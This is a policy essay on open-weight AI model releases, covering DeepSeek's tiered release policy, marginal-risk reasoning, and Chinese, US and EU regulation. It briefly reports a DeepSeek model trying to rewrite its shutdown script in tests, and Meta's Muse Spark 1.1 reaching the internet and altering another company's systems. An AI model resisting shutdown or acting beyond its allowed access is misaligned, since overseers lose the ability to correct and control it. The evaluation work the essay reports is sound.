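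Meta's decisions are clearer evidence that a company chose which weights to publish. The company had published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* reports that the change worried developers who had built projects on Llama. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026), Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October without publishing its weights, then three days later published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open.

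Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, allows a rough estimate of how much the lag depends on Chinese companies' choices. Raschka's lag on 3 December was 93 days, or 177 counting only US models, so it would have been about 84 days longer if Chinese companies had kept their recent models closed. The real difference could be larger, because US developers learn from Chinese models. For example, the head of the software company Replit says the US company Thinking Machines Lab used a Kimi model to help train its open model Inkling, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). The difference could also be smaller, since US companies might have published more if their customers had had no Chinese models to download.

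OpenAI keeps its best models closed, but in 2025 it published an open-weight model, gpt-oss. It delayed the release for extra safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI went ahead after concluding that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

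Closed developers can also change the lag. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). If other closed developers also waited two months and open-weight developers did not, the lag could shrink by up to two months, even if no one released a model earlier than planned.

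### Reasons to publish

Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases attract users around the world and help start-ups find investors and skilled staff. Publication also suits a company that is short of chips, since customers can run the model on their own hardware while the developer trains the next one. Once a company has plenty of chips and a model that customers would pay a high price for, it might earn more by keeping the weights private.

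Publishing weights also benefits the public. Start-ups, teachers and governments can use and adapt models they could not afford to train, and independent researchers can examine them directly. DeepSeek adds that open weights make users less dependent on any single supplier.

That last benefit became more obvious in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government later lifted its controls on Fable. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way, which is a strong argument for open weights in any country that relies on foreign AI.

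Some of these benefits would remain even if developers delayed publication. A hospital that wants to process patient records privately can often use a year-old model, and so can many researchers. A start-up whose competitors use the newest closed models would lose more by waiting, as would a security team whose attackers use them. A rule that delayed publication by a few months would therefore do much less harm than a permanent ban, and it would mainly harm those who need the best models.

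### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek had a poor reputation for safety testing before it announced its policy. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said in December 2025 that the company appeared to have released its V3.2 model without any safety tests. In July 2026, it was one of three companies with a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

The new policy is a 12-page public summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. The fullest account is Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), and Zhao's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) adds some details of the tests. A model goes through these steps:

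1. DeepSeek decides separately whether to publish the weights and whether to offer the model on its own website and programming interface.
2. Its evaluators test the model in four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The last means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.
3. In each domain they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
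4. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without the safeguards that run on its servers, because people who download the model won't have them.
5. They compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed ones, and place it in a tier for each domain.
6. They estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively.
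7. An ethics committee decides whether DeepSeek may publish a model in either of the two higher tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis of how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without server safeguards; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
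| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Committee approval, and an analysis that finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, which DeepSeek must document internally |

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy and technical teams, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

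A model can behave very differently when tested without server safeguards. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, recently evaluated a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's server safeguards and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A downloaded copy runs without those safeguards, so its users would face the higher rate.

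The middle tier matters most for the lag. By definition, a model is at least L2 if it becomes the best open-weight model in a dangerous domain, and it is L3 only if it has also caught up with the best closed models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, was well ahead of earlier open-weight models at hacking but months behind the best closed ones. Under DeepSeek's rules it would probably have been L2, so Zhipu could have published it after extra tests and a committee vote. The policy makes it hard for the lag to fall to zero in a dangerous domain, but it doesn't require a lag of any particular length.

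A model can also move to a lower tier without changing. If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model, it would become L2 once closed developers released something better, and L1 once another company published a stronger open-weight model. The policy would therefore tend to delay publication rather than prevent it, except where the red-line analysis finds the risk unacceptable.

That analysis could be the strictest part of the policy, because it is meant to determine whether a model is too dangerous in itself. But it relies on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits. Liu also doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises like this when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has said firmly that it will continue to publish weights, and it has not yet had to apply the new rules to a model as capable as the best closed models.

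### The marginal-risk standard

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss and DeepSeek's lowest tier both apply a marginal-risk standard, which judges a model by the risk it adds to that of the models already available. Suppose H(c) is the harm to expect each year if anyone can download a model of capability c, and the best open-weight model has capability m. Publishing a model of capability c then adds

H(c) − H(m)

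if c is greater than m, and roughly nothing otherwise. This is sensible for a single decision. Withholding a model that is no better than one people already have protects nobody and deprives users of whatever else the model offers.

Harm can accumulate when developers apply the standard repeatedly. Suppose each new generation of models adds 2 units of expected harm and developers consider up to 3 units acceptable. Every release passes the test, but after ten generations the expected harm has risen by 20 units, almost seven times what developers would have accepted in a single release. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's test for gpt-oss on similar grounds, calling its standard of comparison a "moving target". DeepSeek's evaluators record the cumulative risk, which could solve the problem, but the policy sets no limit on it.

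The result also depends on which models count as already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones. That test is more lenient than a comparison with open models alone, because it counts a capability as available even when a closed developer keeps some control over how people use it. DeepSeek's lowest tier counts only open-weight models, which makes more sense for an agreement meant to keep a capability from other states.

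The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) does not require developers to protect the unreleased weights of a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, because a thief would gain little by stealing them. As a result, each strong open-weight release also removes the duty to protect some closed models.

### An example with three developers

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability in month 0. Developers A, B and C can match it after 3, 6 and 9 months, and each normally publishes its weights immediately. Open-weight models then lag the closed model by 3 months. If A withholds its model, the lag becomes 6 months, because B publishes next.

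| Developers who publish | Lag |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 months |
| B and C | 6 months |
| Only C | 9 months |
| None | Longer than 9 months, until a fourth developer publishes |

If A withholds its model, society has three more months to prepare. Withholding B's model achieves nothing unless A also withholds, since anyone who wants the capability can download A's model in month 3. Companies further behind therefore have little reason to hold back while the leader publishes.

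A's decision also changes how strictly B must judge its own model. If A publishes, B's model adds nothing to what people can already download, and under rules like DeepSeek's it could be L1 by then. The same lower bar would apply to every later developer. If A withholds, B's model would be the first public one with the capability, so B would have to treat it as at least L2 and get its committee's approval. Only B, as the next developer in line, would face this higher bar.

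Each developer can also point out that someone else will publish soon. If public access to the capability causes h units of harm a month, developer A can say that its release adds only 3h, because B will publish three months later. B can say the same about C. If both consider 3h acceptable, both publish, even though they might have agreed that releasing the capability at all was a mistake. A promise from C not to publish would weaken B's excuse. If the next developer after C needed 24 months, B's release would make the capability public 18 months sooner and add 18h.

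The example assumes that each developer works alone. If B learns from A's published models, A would slow B down by withholding a model, and the lag would grow by more than three months. The experience with Inkling suggests this happens, though nobody has measured the effect. Distillation from closed models would have the opposite effect, since B could keep learning without A.

Voluntary restraint becomes much less likely to work as the number of developers grows. *Red Lines* (2026), a US report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of withholding a given capability and decided independently, the chance that all of them would withhold it would be 1 in 128. A government that regulates all seven could decide for them, so national policy matters more here than any one company's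 rules.

### China's choice between openness and control

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, as Webster points out, but it has not. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and the sources did not know whether they would take effect.

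Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, openness and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Some commentators concluded that China had decided in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by warning about loss of control. Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

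So far companies have continued to publish weights. Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3 later that month and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Webster infers that Beijing did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. State support has also helped Chinese open-weight developers, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that this support may not last.

A threat to Chinese networks seems the most likely reason for China to restrict open-weight releases, because an attacker abroad could use a Chinese model to hack Chinese companies. Webster thinks dissidents' use of these models is a less likely reason, since the state already closely monitors online communication. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), expects that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are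 too dangerous to release.

At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed that developers should only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced models would need a security review. Under the proposal, the government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China. These tiers resemble DeepSeek's three, but the government could apply them to every Chinese company at once.

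### The American debate

The debate in Washington has mostly been about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese open-weight models. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions, partly in response to the alleged copying of US models. Companies that depend on the Chinese models objected strongly.

Huxiu describes two open letters from July 2026. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, sent one, signed by 179 founders and member companies, to the White House's science and technology office. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published the other, which had 133 signatories within four days. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic had not signed at the time. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. The start-ups want safeguards based on what a model can do, who uses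 it and how, instead of a general ban.

The signatories have much to lose from a ban. A partner at the investment firm a16z estimates that 80% of the open-source AI start-ups that seek its funding build on Chinese models. Nvidia benefits from anything that leads more companies to buy chips. These interests don't make the letters wrong, but how much a ban would hurt American companies is a separate question from whether it would keep dangerous models away from a rival state.

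A ban on American use would do little for that second purpose, because foreign governments could still download the models from servers outside the United States. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) responds to the claim that no ban on open weights can work by pointing out that many users rely on platforms such as Hugging Face or on American cloud companies, which US law can reach. This is a good answer for ordinary companies and less organised criminals, but a poor one for a state with its own data centres. MacCarthy accepts that controlling use abroad would take international cooperation, above all with China.

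MacCarthy reports that the federal government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, it omits the models for which review before release is most useful, since a developer can't correct them afterwards. During cybersecurity tests, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. MacCarthy argues that Meta should have to test Muse Spark 1.2 just as thoroughly, even though it planned to publish the weights.

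MacCarthy thinks the exclusion also weakens the American position in talks with China. If every model had to pass a safety review before companies could sell or use it in the United States, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to accept common standards. Such a review would work more slowly than a ban in China, but it could influence release decisions without Beijing's agreement.

### The European Union's rules

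The EU's AI Act treats open-weight models more leniently unless they are very capable. Under Article 53 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

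The exception does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents whether or not they publish the weights. Kimi K3 almost certainly falls into this group. DeepSeek V4 Pro was probably so close to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that small differences in how a developer counts training compute could change which rules apply. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

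The Act doesn't set a capability above which nobody may publish weights. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to setting a limit. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise resembles DeepSeek's red lines and leaves most of the judgement to the developer.

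These rules apply to companies that offer models in the EU. Their effect extends further when models are published, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy European regulators will usually publish the same file for everyone. But Europeans can also download models published by developers that ignore the European market.

### What outsiders can check

After each release, outsiders can check whether DeepSeek followed part of its policy. The company promises to state in the model's documentation that it assessed the model, which risks the assessment covered and why it decided to publish. Anyone can then download the model, test it without safeguards and compare it with earlier open-weight models, or with closed models through their developers' services. If DeepSeek placed a model in too low a tier, independent tests might reveal the mistake, but too late to withdraw the weights.

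DeepSeek promises only to document the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so nobody outside the company can check it. ChinaTechNews notes that the company makes no commitment to publish the full analysis. A government that wanted to rely on this promise could ask for inspectors to read the analysis in confidence, before publication. The inspectors would also need the test results, because a developer could set its red lines so that its model passes.

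Outsiders can more easily tell when a company has published a model's weights than when it has withheld them. If DeepSeek offers a model on its website but never publishes the weights, outsiders can see that it has withheld something, but if the model stays inside the company, they may not know that it exists. Inspectors who monitor training would know which large models a company had trained, and could ask what had become of each one.

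Private sharing would be the hardest part to verify. A company that has promised not to publish a model could still give the weights to its government, the armed forces or a favoured customer. An inspector at the company's data centre might see a large transfer over the network but could easily miss a copy carried out on a portable drive.

A rule against publication could make the lag look longer than it is. Suppose China allowed its companies to share their best models only within the country. The published lag might rise from 93 days to 177, but Chinese companies and the Chinese state would have the same models as before. The rule would help deny the models to terrorists and smaller states, who would probably have to wait longer for them. A rival worried about China's own abilities would gain nothing from it.

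The rival might even know less than before. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own machines because the weights were public. If China kept the weights of such models private, American testers would depend on whatever access Chinese companies allowed, and each government would have to estimate what the other could do. States that wanted to publish less but have more assurance about each other's AI would therefore need to agree on some access to unpublished models, such as joint tests at a site both sides trusted.
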